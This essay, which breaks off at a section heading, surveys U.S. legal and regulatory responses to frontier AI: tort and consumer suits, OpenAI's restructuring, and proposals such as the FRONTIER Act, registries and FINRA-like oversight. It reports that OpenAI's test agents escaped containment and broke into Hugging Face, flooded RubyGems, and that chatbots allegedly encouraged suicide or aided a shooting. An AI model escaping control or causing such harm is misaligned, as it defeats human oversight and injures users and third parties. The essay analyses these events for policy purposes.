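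A separate case in federal court concerns a man who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. In April 2026 a judge let it proceed alongside a similar suit in state court, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026). The ruling concerned which court should hear the claims and did not address whether OpenAI is liable.

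### The speech defense

The First Amendment limits the damages courts can award over speech, because courts are part of the government. The Supreme Court established this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, when it overturned a $500,000 award to an Alabama official over errors in a newspaper advertisement. AI companies argue that a judgment over a chatbot's words would be the same kind of government action.

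Their best precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms in 1988 that *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* had identified as safe, and they sued the publisher. A federal appeals court ruled against them. It reasoned that product liability law covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it, and held that a publisher has no duty to check an author's facts.

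FIRE thinks the same reasoning should protect AI developers. Courts used it to reject a suit that blamed Dungeons & Dragons for a young man's suicide, and another that blamed video games for the Columbine shooting. FIRE adds that a developer is in a worse position than a newspaper because it can't read every sentence before a user does. If it were liable for whatever the model got wrong, it would have to use crude restrictions and might block whole subjects, starting with the practical ones that people find most useful, such as how to spot a cavity or which cleaning chemicals are safe.

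This argument is serious for a chatbot that answers a question about mushrooms, but it fits other uses less well. FIRE accepts that a system acting as a companion or an agent may raise different issues. The judges in *Winter* distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. They also suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be treated like the charts. An agent that runs commands on someone else's server is more like a tool than an encyclopedia.

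Plaintiffs have also learned to base claims on something other than what a chatbot says. Conway's ruling in Garcia rested on missing age checks and reporting tools, which a company could add without changing any opinion the chatbot expresses. The Raines demand age verification, which controls who can use the service, and compulsory refusals, which control what the model may say and are therefore more exposed to a First Amendment challenge. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, but the negligence claim is mostly about the company's decision not to call the police.

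Judges have given few answers so far. In May 2025, OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia over ChatGPT's false statement that a radio host, Mark Walters, had been sued over alleged embezzlement. Gibson Dunn (2025), OpenAI's law firm, calls it the first such case against an AI developer. *America's AI Rules Are Being Written in Courtrooms* (Jamison and Chelle, 2026) attributes the result to the context, ChatGPT's disclaimers and the lack of "actual malice", which means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly ignoring the possibility. Those are ordinary defamation defenses, so the ruling gives AI output no special protection.

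The next test of existing law may come from Florida, where families and survivors of a 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing OpenAI. One widow says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she has told the court that the First Amendment does not protect the company from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI asked the judge in late November to dismiss the amended suits, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

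AI companies have mostly not used the defense that social media companies rely on, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people post. Moody's suggests this is because a chatbot's maker helps create what the chatbot says.

### Consumer protection

The FTC considers a practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. It considers a practice unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the benefits do not outweigh. Khan argues that failing to take adequate precautions can meet the unfairness test. The deception test is easier to apply to AI. The commission used it against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer". Its final order in 2025 made the company pay $193,000 and stop making claims it could not support.

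The commission can demand information from a company without accusing it of anything. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Google's parent, Alphabet, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children who use them. Its power to punish is weaker, because it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban, only for breaking an existing order or a specific rule. Its priorities also change with its leadership, and Khan complains that the Trump administration has stopped enforcing laws against wealthy interests.

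State attorneys general have similar laws, and most can seek penalties for a first violation. They have been more active. Forty-two of them wrote to AI companies in December 2025 to demand better safeguards and testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. By June 2026 a coalition was investigating OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026), and Florida sued the company the same month.

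On October 14 eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They filed separately but used the same counsel, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged suicide or violence, reinforced delusions or gave dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent.

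A state that sues OpenAI over a misleading safety claim avoids two problems that the families face. It does not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. The speech defense is weak, because the suit is about OpenAI's own marketing and the First Amendment does not protect misleading advertising.

According to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026), the states also claim public nuisance and want penalties, the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed, and changes to how ChatGPT treats them. They ask for limits on developing models that can improve themselves as well. Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, one of the few places where a consumer law comes close to covering the Hugging Face incident.

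OpenAI says that no system is perfect and that it has added age-specific protections, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). The suits are less than two months old, and each is in its own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Counting Florida's suit, courts in nine states could reach different answers on much the same evidence.

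### Charity law and OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit's stated purpose was to develop AI that benefits all of humanity, and the law requires a charity to follow its purpose. When OpenAI announced plans in 2024 to end the nonprofit's control of the business, it faced a legal question that Google or Meta would not have.

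The public cannot enforce a charity's promises directly. In 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*, Rose Chan Loui, a nonprofit law specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, says the parties who can sue in California are the charity, its members, officers and directors, anyone with a contractual or property right to get the assets back, and the attorney general. A donor normally does not qualify. If the attorney general does nothing, a judge might let someone else speak for the public.

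Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024, arguing that his donations came with a promise that it would remain a charity. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial because she could not tell whether he had the right to sue. But she wrote that if a charitable trust existed, preventing a breach of it would be in the public interest.

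In his lawsuit against OpenAI, Elon Musk wanted more than $130 billion returned to the nonprofit, the restructuring undone, and Sam Altman and Greg Brockman removed as leaders (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). He lost on May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial. The nine jurors found unanimously that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted their advisory verdict (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). The time limit was three years for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment (The Free Press Journal, *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*). Musk said he would appeal. The jurors answered questions only about timing (The Decoder, 2026, *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss*), so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

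The attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings, got more without a trial. OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, so both could have challenged its restructuring plan. In May 2025 OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control after all, and in October both officials conditionally allowed a revised restructuring. The nonprofit appoints the new company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider the mission and not shareholders' returns. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the company has to tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

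Of the results existing law has produced so far, these conditions come closest to the decisions the public has no vote on, and nobody had to be hurt first. But the safety committee still has to choose to use its power, and members of the public cannot make it do so. The method is also hard to repeat because Google, Meta and Anthropic did not start as charities, so an attorney general has no charitable purpose to hold them to.

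### Harm without a plaintiff

The suits by families are strong partly because an identifiable person died and the company has a written record of what the chatbot told that person. Most of the harm people expect from more capable models would be harder to sue over. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses AI to steal someone's bank password. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company made it. Interference in an election may injure no one in a way that tort law recognizes, and if a million people each lose a small amount, the loss may be too small for any of them to sue over.

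Consumer law can apply even if nobody was injured, but only if there is a consumer or a public statement. It is harder to apply when a company tests an unreleased model on its own servers and makes no promises about it. Charity law covers that situation only at OpenAI.

Tort law is also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that a final judgment can come several years or even decades after a claim is filed, and that most viable claims settle first. A settlement compensates the plaintiff but leaves the next one to argue the same question again, as happened after Garcia. The researchers still think the threat of long litigation makes companies more careful, but if they had to choose between tort law and regulation for frontier AI, they would probably choose regulation.

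## The case for new binding rules

On September 29, 2026, several large technology companies signed an accord after a meeting at the White House. They promised controls on their models during training and deployment, teams to check those controls, outside auditors, and a committee of directors to read the audits. Nobody can enforce the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). People who want new binding rules would write promises like these into a statute, with a penalty for breaking them.

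Proposals for new binding rules range from a duty to tell the government that a model exists to a ban on the most capable systems. A state could adopt some of them on its own, while others need Congress.

### A registry of models

In July 2023, Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register their most advanced AI models with the government before deploying them in the country. A developer would report how much computing power and data it used in training, where the data came from, how many parameters the model has, which tests it ran, and what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks. Outsiders know little about frontier models beyond what the companies choose to disclose. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) points out that governments register land, cars, pesticides and lawyers so that courts and regulators can find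 them. The AI registry would not set a safety standard, and the public would not see the information developers report.

Buyers would do much of the enforcing. A business would face penalties if it bought access to a model without checking that the model was registered, much as employers in the United States must check that new workers may legally work there. If officials suspended a model's registration, business customers would have to stop using it. Hadfield calls this an off-switch, and it would work on foreign developers too. She also wants a separate registry for AI agents that sign contracts or spend money, so that anyone they cheat can find out whom to sue.

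Hadfield expects the burden on developers to be small, though the registry would need expert staff. The obvious weakness is that listing models does not make them safer, and officials could suspend a model without a standard for deciding when to do so. Hadfield responds that leading scientists disagree about how dangerous the models are, and that governments cannot write a sensible standard until they can see what the companies are building. A state could also set up a registry, but a suspension would bind only buyers in that state. New York's new disclosure statement comes close to a registry, but it identifies the company and its owners and does not describe each model.

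### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Liability law leaves a developer free to build what it likes as long as it pays for any harm it causes. Strict liability would make it pay even if it had been careful, so a victim would not have to prove negligence.

Strict liability alone does little about a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts collect part of that cost early, by awarding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company was running a much larger risk. Compulsory insurance would collect part of it before any accident, through premiums. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Its expected cost is only $1 billion, because it can't lose more than it is worth. If the law made it buy $200 billion of insurance, the insurer would have to charge at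 least $2 billion, which would raise the developer's expected cost to about $3 billion.

Ordinary insurance policies cover far less than that. Nuclear power has the same problem, and the Price-Anderson Act addresses it by requiring each reactor operator to buy private insurance and all operators to share the cost of an accident that exceeds that coverage, up to a cap. Congress could require frontier AI developers to pool their risk too, though there are far fewer of them to share it.

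In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) objects to making developers pay for what their customers do. He argues that the victim of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and that AI will be at least as basic to the economy as telephones. Courts limit liability to harm a company could have foreseen, but intelligence is involved in everything people do, so it is hard to say which misuse a developer could not foresee. Plaintiffs also tend to sue the defendant with the most money. In the 1980s, he adds, uncertainty about lawsuits left vaccine makers, airplane makers and day care providers struggling to afford insurance or unable to get it.

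The comparison with a phone company fits some AI services better than others. A phone company does not listen to its customers' calls, while OpenAI's safety system flagged the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations and the company closed the account. Ball also accepts that a developer should be liable when its model escapes from a test and harms strangers. Most tort law is state law, so state courts or legislatures could make these changes without Congress.

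### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Ball proposes protecting developers from some lawsuits if they accept outside supervision. A legislature would set up a commission to license private standards bodies. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would publish technical standards for safety and security and audit each member once a year. A certified developer could not be sued in tort over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. The protection would lapse if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would never cover consumer protection claims or the developer's own use of its models.

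The design would give companies a reason not to shop for the most lenient certifying body. If the commission revoked a body's license for negligence, every company that body had certified would lose its protection at once, including those that had done nothing wrong.

Ball took much of this from a proposal by Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, for what they call regulatory markets. The government would set an outcome, and licensed private regulators would compete to work out how companies should achieve it. For example, it might require that a model make it no easier for a terrorist to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Under their proposal, a company would have to have a regulator but could choose which one, whereas Ball would let it opt out and risk liability in court.

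The protection would make it harder for some victims to win lawsuits. If OpenAI had held a certificate, the widow suing it over the Florida State University shooting would probably have had to show recklessness or gross negligence, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. Ball replies that the standards would prevent some of the harm. He would also accept weaker forms of protection, such as one that stops at $500 million in property damage, or a presumption that the company took reasonable care, which a plaintiff could try to disprove.

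Another difficulty is that Ball's plan depends on the liability he criticizes. AI companies would join to avoid lawsuits, so they have little reason to do so if they keep winning or cheaply settling cases over misuse. Ball designed the plan so that a state could adopt it, though he would prefer a single federal version.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would make outside checks compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists the sponsors. As of mid-September, the bill was waiting for a committee hearing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared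 Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

Larger companies have more duties, and each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it. The bill counts a company's affiliates and looks back over 36 months.

| Tier | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
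| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published safety framework; yearly independent audit; registration; regular summaries of the risks of internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

Much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles the state laws it would largely displace, but the bill departs from California's SB 53 in three ways that affect how the public's representatives can influence a developer. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer decide everything in its own framework. Loss of control of a model would count as a reportable incident even if nobody was hurt. And a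 licensed verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough, while an auditor under the Illinois law judges whether the company is complying.

The verifier could see unredacted records and question staff, and its work would cover models that the company uses only internally. It would send each report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company would then have 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether the proposed fixes are enough. The company would have to publish a redacted copy of the report.

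The verifier's standard is looser than it sounds. Risk is acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A developer that expected $500 billion in benefits could pass with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, because the expected harm is only $10 billion. The Under Secretary's rules for assessments might tighten the standard, but the bill sets no upper limit on the risk.

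Violations of most duties cost up to $1 million each, and every day counts as a separate violation, so a month-long breach could cost about $30 million. Operating a frontier model without registering costs a large developer $10,000 a day. The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who signs up to receive the reports, so there would be many more possible enforcers than under SB 53. Members of the public could report incidents confidentially but could not themselves sue for the penalties.

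The bill also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Disobeying an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and willful disobedience would be a crime. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

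OpenAI supports the independent audits the bill would require, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. So does Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, but it wants the government to be able to press a company to close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent." Ramzanali and Lenhart report that critics made a similar complaint about a draft bill that Anthropic privately gave to lawmakers. The critics doubted that officials would ever use the power to block a dangerous model, because the draft set the bar for using it so high. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft.

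In *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, the commentator amuseonx worries that if only a few organizations qualify as verifiers, companies will wait months for an appointment, and the shortage could act as a ban that no one voted for. The bill partly addresses this. The duty to hire a verifier applies only to the largest companies and starts a year after Commerce licenses a verifier with room for a client. Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether there are enough verifiers and how independent they are.

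Independence may be the harder problem, because each developer chooses its own verifier. Commerce could revoke a verifier's license if a model the verifier had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had warned about the problem. But the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe except in cases of willful misconduct, so losing its license is the main penalty a careless verifier faces.

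States can require audits, as Illinois has done, and California will soon designate organizations to verify AI risks. Only Congress could give the Commerce Department the emergency power.

### An industry body modeled on FINRA

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials write the minimum requirements. A self-regulatory organization would instead let the industry draft the rules and a government agency approve them. FINRA works this way for American securities brokers, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is the best-known advocate of one for AI. The Trump administration was considering one by July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told the president that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

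The most detailed proposal is *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas 2026). Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to join an oversight organization modeled on FINRA. Its staff would audit how members choose training data, train their models and monitor them after release. Members could not deploy a model, even internally, until it passed safety evaluations. A company that lost a dispute could appeal to the organization's board, then to the supervising agency, and then to a federal court.

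The usual worry about self-regulation is that companies will write rules that suit them. Thomas proposes a board on which independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three. The companies would elect the industry members, while an independent candidate would need majority support from both the industry members and the sitting independent members. If the organization did not produce a rule the agency had asked for, the agency could write its own, and Thomas thinks companies would rather draft a rule themselves than have the agency do it.

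Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for the cost of one good AI engineer. He would fund this expertise through a charge on companies that sell computing power, and they would pass the charge on to everyone who buys AI services.

Ramzanali and Lenhart object that FINRA depends on securities law and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and that federal courts have tied its legitimacy to the SEC's supervision. They also cite Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial regulation, which found little evidence that FINRA polices brokers adequately even with the SEC supervising it. Thomas agrees that a supervisor is essential and would build one out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates models.

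Close supervision can slow decisions. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, traces how such supervision grew in finance. In the 1930s the SEC let the stock exchanges govern themselves and kept its own powers in reserve. Congress expanded those powers in 1975 after self-regulation had proved inadequate, and more of the industry's rules and punishments came to need federal approval or review. More recently, a federal appeals court found at an early stage of one case that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body that could keep a model off the market would face the same demand for review, which would slow it down. The article proposes several smaller bodies, each under an existing agency. One for cyber risks might answer to the government's cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks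 to the Department of Health and Human Services. The government would still decide whether to block a model.

Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, goes further and argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution requires the president, a court or the head of a department to appoint people who exercise significant federal power, and none of them appoints FINRA's officials. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made this argument in a pending case, and no court has yet abolished FINRA on those grounds. A ruling against FINRA could still undo an AI regulator modeled on it.

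A state could not create this body on the same terms, because only Congress can make membership compulsory nationwide and exempt the companies from federal antitrust law when they cooperate on safety. Thomas suggests that the president could start a voluntary version under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government organize industry for national defense.

### A new expert agency

Ramzanali and Lenhart want a permanent federal agency instead. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, protect personal data and encourage competition. They argue that rules for a few frontier companies would miss much of the problem, since developers train models on data from the web and data brokers, run them on cloud services, and reach users through search engines, browsers and app stores. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed something narrower, modeled on the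 Federal Aviation Administration. It could block the release of a model from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

Thomas doubts that a new agency would be ready in time. He thinks it would be the hardest option to get through Congress and could take years to set up. Federal pay rules would make it hard to hire engineers, and ordinary rulemaking is slow. The agency would also be less independent than such agencies once were, because the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas thinks an industry body's board could be better protected from political pressure.

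He concedes that Congress could give an agency higher salaries, industry funding and faster procedures, but objects that it never has. That is a fair reason to doubt that Congress will, but it does not show that an agency would work worse than his plan. His plan also depends on a difficult vote in Congress, because it needs a statute to turn CAISI into a full supervising agency. The two plans may differ mainly in who drafts the technical rules, since both need officials who can enforce them.

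A state can create its own office, as New York has done, but the office's powers stop at what the state can regulate.

### Approval before release or training

Any of these bodies could receive the power to approve models. Hassabis describes a gradual version in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A standards body would use benchmarks to decide which models count as frontier models, and companies would voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release. Once the review had proved reliable, passing it could become compulsory. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models now, and has said third-party audits alone are not enough.

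It is hard to decide what a model must do to pass a safety test. Drug companies know which risks to test for and how to run a clinical trial because the science already exists. Hadfield points out that tests of AI models are improvised and change with each generation, so governments have not said what result is acceptable. A bad test could delay a safe model for months or let a dangerous one through. Hassabis proposes making a test compulsory only after it has worked.

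This does not help much with approval before training, because there is no model to test yet and larger models sometimes gain abilities that nobody predicted. A regulator could judge only the company's plans, security and record. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, took roughly this approach and would have required safety protocols before training. A state could make approval a condition of selling to its residents, but a developer could still train a model elsewhere and use it internally.

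### A ban and a treaty

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the strictest proposal on September 3, 2026. They cited the Hugging Face break-in in their announcement, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new regulator has safety rules and a way to review models. The regulator would be a cabinet-level agency, according to MeriTalk.

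Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The definition also covers a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so.

A court could read the second definition as a ban on products that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell today. The definition requires a broad range of tasks, not all of them, and current models match skilled people on many kinds of intellectual work. Supporters can reply that lawmakers could tighten the wording, and that a rule requiring proof of danger would come too late for a system nobody can control. The first definition suits that argument much better, though a regulator would still need a way to test whether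 a system could overthrow a government before any attempt.

A ban in one country would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, so the bill directs the government to pursue international agreements, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. OpenAI's Sam Altman has proposed a US-led international forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

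Ball sees no path to a global system while the United States and China compete over the technology. He also doubts that anyone could enforce limits without watching how every country uses AI. He advises building rules at home that other countries could copy when the opportunity arises. Google has suggested a more modest arrangement, in which each country tests its own companies' models and accepts other countries' approvals.

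The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so only the federal government can make them. A state could ban superintelligence within its borders, but developers could move the work to another state.

### What each option would have required of OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in is a hard test for these proposals because OpenAI ran the agents itself and had not released the model that did most of the damage. The table covers that model and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on July 9, as if each proposal had already been in force.

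| Option | Before the escape on July 8 | July 8 to 21 | After disclosure | Who could adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registry of models | Register Sol before release; nothing for the unreleased model | Nothing | Officials could suspend Sol's registration | Congress, or a state for its own buyers |
| Strict liability and insurance | Buy insurance, perhaps after an inspection by the insurer | Nothing | Compensate Hugging Face for recognized losses, without proof of carelessness | State courts or legislatures, or Congress |
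| Voluntary certification | If OpenAI joined, pass a yearly audit | Nothing | Face the same lawsuits as today, and possibly lose the certificate | A state or Congress |
| FRONTIER Act | Keep a safety framework, pass a yearly audit, and have a verifier assess internal use | Report the loss of control within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened | Possible extra assessment; fines if OpenAI broke a duty | Congress; a state could require the audits |
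| FINRA-type body | Pass evaluations before using the model internally | Follow whatever reporting rules the body had written | Extra testing or monitoring; the supervising agency could impose fines | Congress |
| New expert agency | Follow its rules on safety testing | Follow its reporting rules | Face enforcement; the agency could block the unreleased model if it had Amodei's proposed power | Congress; a state could create a smaller one |
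| Approval before release | Pass a review of Sol | Nothing | Pass a review before releasing the other model | Congress, or a state for sales to its residents |
| Ban and pause | Stop advanced development until a regulator had rules | Nothing, if OpenAI had obeyed | Nothing, if OpenAI had obeyed | Congress |
| Treaty | Depends on its terms | Depends on its terms | Depends on its terms | Federal government |

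Requiring approval before release would have missed the main problem, because OpenAI was not releasing the more dangerous model. It was running the kind of hacking test that a regulator would want to see before approving a model. Compulsory reviews would probably lead to more such tests, so they would need rules on how to contain models during testing. A 30-day review of Sol could have started on June 9 and covered June 27, when a monitoring alert led OpenAI's staff to an earlier run of the same exercises. The review would have helped only if OpenAI had to tell the reviewers about the alert as well as hand over the model.

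A verifier under the FRONTIER Act would have had a better chance of learning about the alert, because it could ask for internal records. Even then, the bill's deadlines might have been too slow. If the verifier had heard about the alert on June 27 and decided that day that OpenAI's safeguards were no longer adequate, it would have had until July 4 to send its report. OpenAI would then have had until July 11 to answer, three days after the agents escaped on July 8. The bill provides a faster route only for an imminent catastrophic risk, which the verifier must refer to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

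The reporting rule would have changed little in this case, since OpenAI publicly disclosed the activity two days after noticing it. The rule might have made more difference in May, when OpenAI's agents flooded the RubyGems software registry and OpenAI did not formally report it to the European Commission. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI says those agents were doing harmless tasks, so it could have argued that it never lost control of them.

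After July 21 the Under Secretary could have ordered an extra assessment of OpenAI. Suspending the unreleased model would have been harder to justify. The break-in caused nothing close to 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, so the Secretary would have had to find that the same model was about to do something far worse.

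## The case against giving government more control

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models without such a law, and critics of government control see this as a preview of what officials would do with more power. Other critics worry more about China, whose developers don't have to follow American law. Some also think AI companies can agree on limits among themselves long before Congress passes a law.

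### Control over models as control over speech

People use AI models to write, argue and do research, and the First Amendment protects much of that as speech. A writer at the Cato Institute argues that officials who can keep a model off the market could use that power to control speech. The usual reasons for granting the power are the risks of hacking and weapons, but no statute limits it to those risks. A president could punish a company whose model seemed "too woke" and call the decision a safety measure.

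Officials might not need to block a model's release to influence its developer. A developer spends heavily on a model before it can sell it, so an administration that controls the release can ask for concessions in return for approval. The James Madison Institute, a conservative think tank in Florida, warns that the first concessions might serve the public and later ones might restrict speech. Such pressure is usually called jawboning, which means using threats to get what officials could not lawfully order.

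The worry has some basis. President Trump has signed an executive order against "woke AI", and the Federal Trade Commission has signaled that it may treat a model's ideological bias as a deceptive practice.

### What the executive did without a new statute

The strongest evidence for the argument comes from the summer of 2026. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of these models can voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

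The order says it does not authorize any mandatory license. An article in Just Security explains that the president could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority, and the order invokes none. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), the order set up compulsory preapproval anyway.

Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) described this as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, until July 1. A company that cannot check every user's nationality has few other ways to obey such a ban.

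The Commerce Department normally gets its export powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The act lets the department skip public comment and shields most of its decisions from ordinary court review, so that officials can move quickly when technology might reach an adversary. In this case, officials used the law to take a product away from American customers.

On June 26, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It said it did not think this "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI never received an order, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

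Also on July 8, OpenAI's agents, some of them running GPT-5.6 Sol, escaped their test environment. OpenAI's monitoring had raised an alert on June 27, one day into the limited release. Either officials did not hear about the alert or they cleared the model anyway. Because of the secrecy, outsiders cannot tell which.

The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it. Several senators wrote to ask for details, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In the article, Adam Conner, a vice president at the liberal think tank, imagines how officials could abuse such a system by secretly naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee, or by holding back one company's model while allowing a rival's. Conner does not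 allege that either has happened, but the public would have no reliable way to find out.

| Action | Legal basis | What the public could see | Who could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on early access, June 2 | The president's general authority; no statute named for the framework | The order, but not the classified test | Nobody can enforce the order in court |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 12 | Export law | That the models had gone, but no published reasoning | Anthropic, mainly on constitutional grounds |
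| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June 26 | None; a request | OpenAI's announcement | There was no order to challenge |
| Testing framework, August | The June order | Press reports | Outsiders cannot challenge terms they have not seen |

The Cato piece overstates the problem when it concludes that a company has no way to take the government to court over such decisions. In a separate dispute, Anthropic refused a Pentagon contract unless the Pentagon promised not to use its models for autonomous killer robots or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain threat, which would have forced Amazon, Google, Nvidia and others to stop doing business with it. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge called the Pentagon's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us*. The government has kept fighting the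 case.

A court can therefore restrain officials who punish a company for its views. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defense, probably helped Anthropic by complaining on television about a company inserting its "policy preferences" into military operations. Retaliation is harder to prove when officials don't state their motives. Michael has since become vice chair of a White House task force on AI and has said the administration will probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate".

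### Presidential regulation, and the case for a statute

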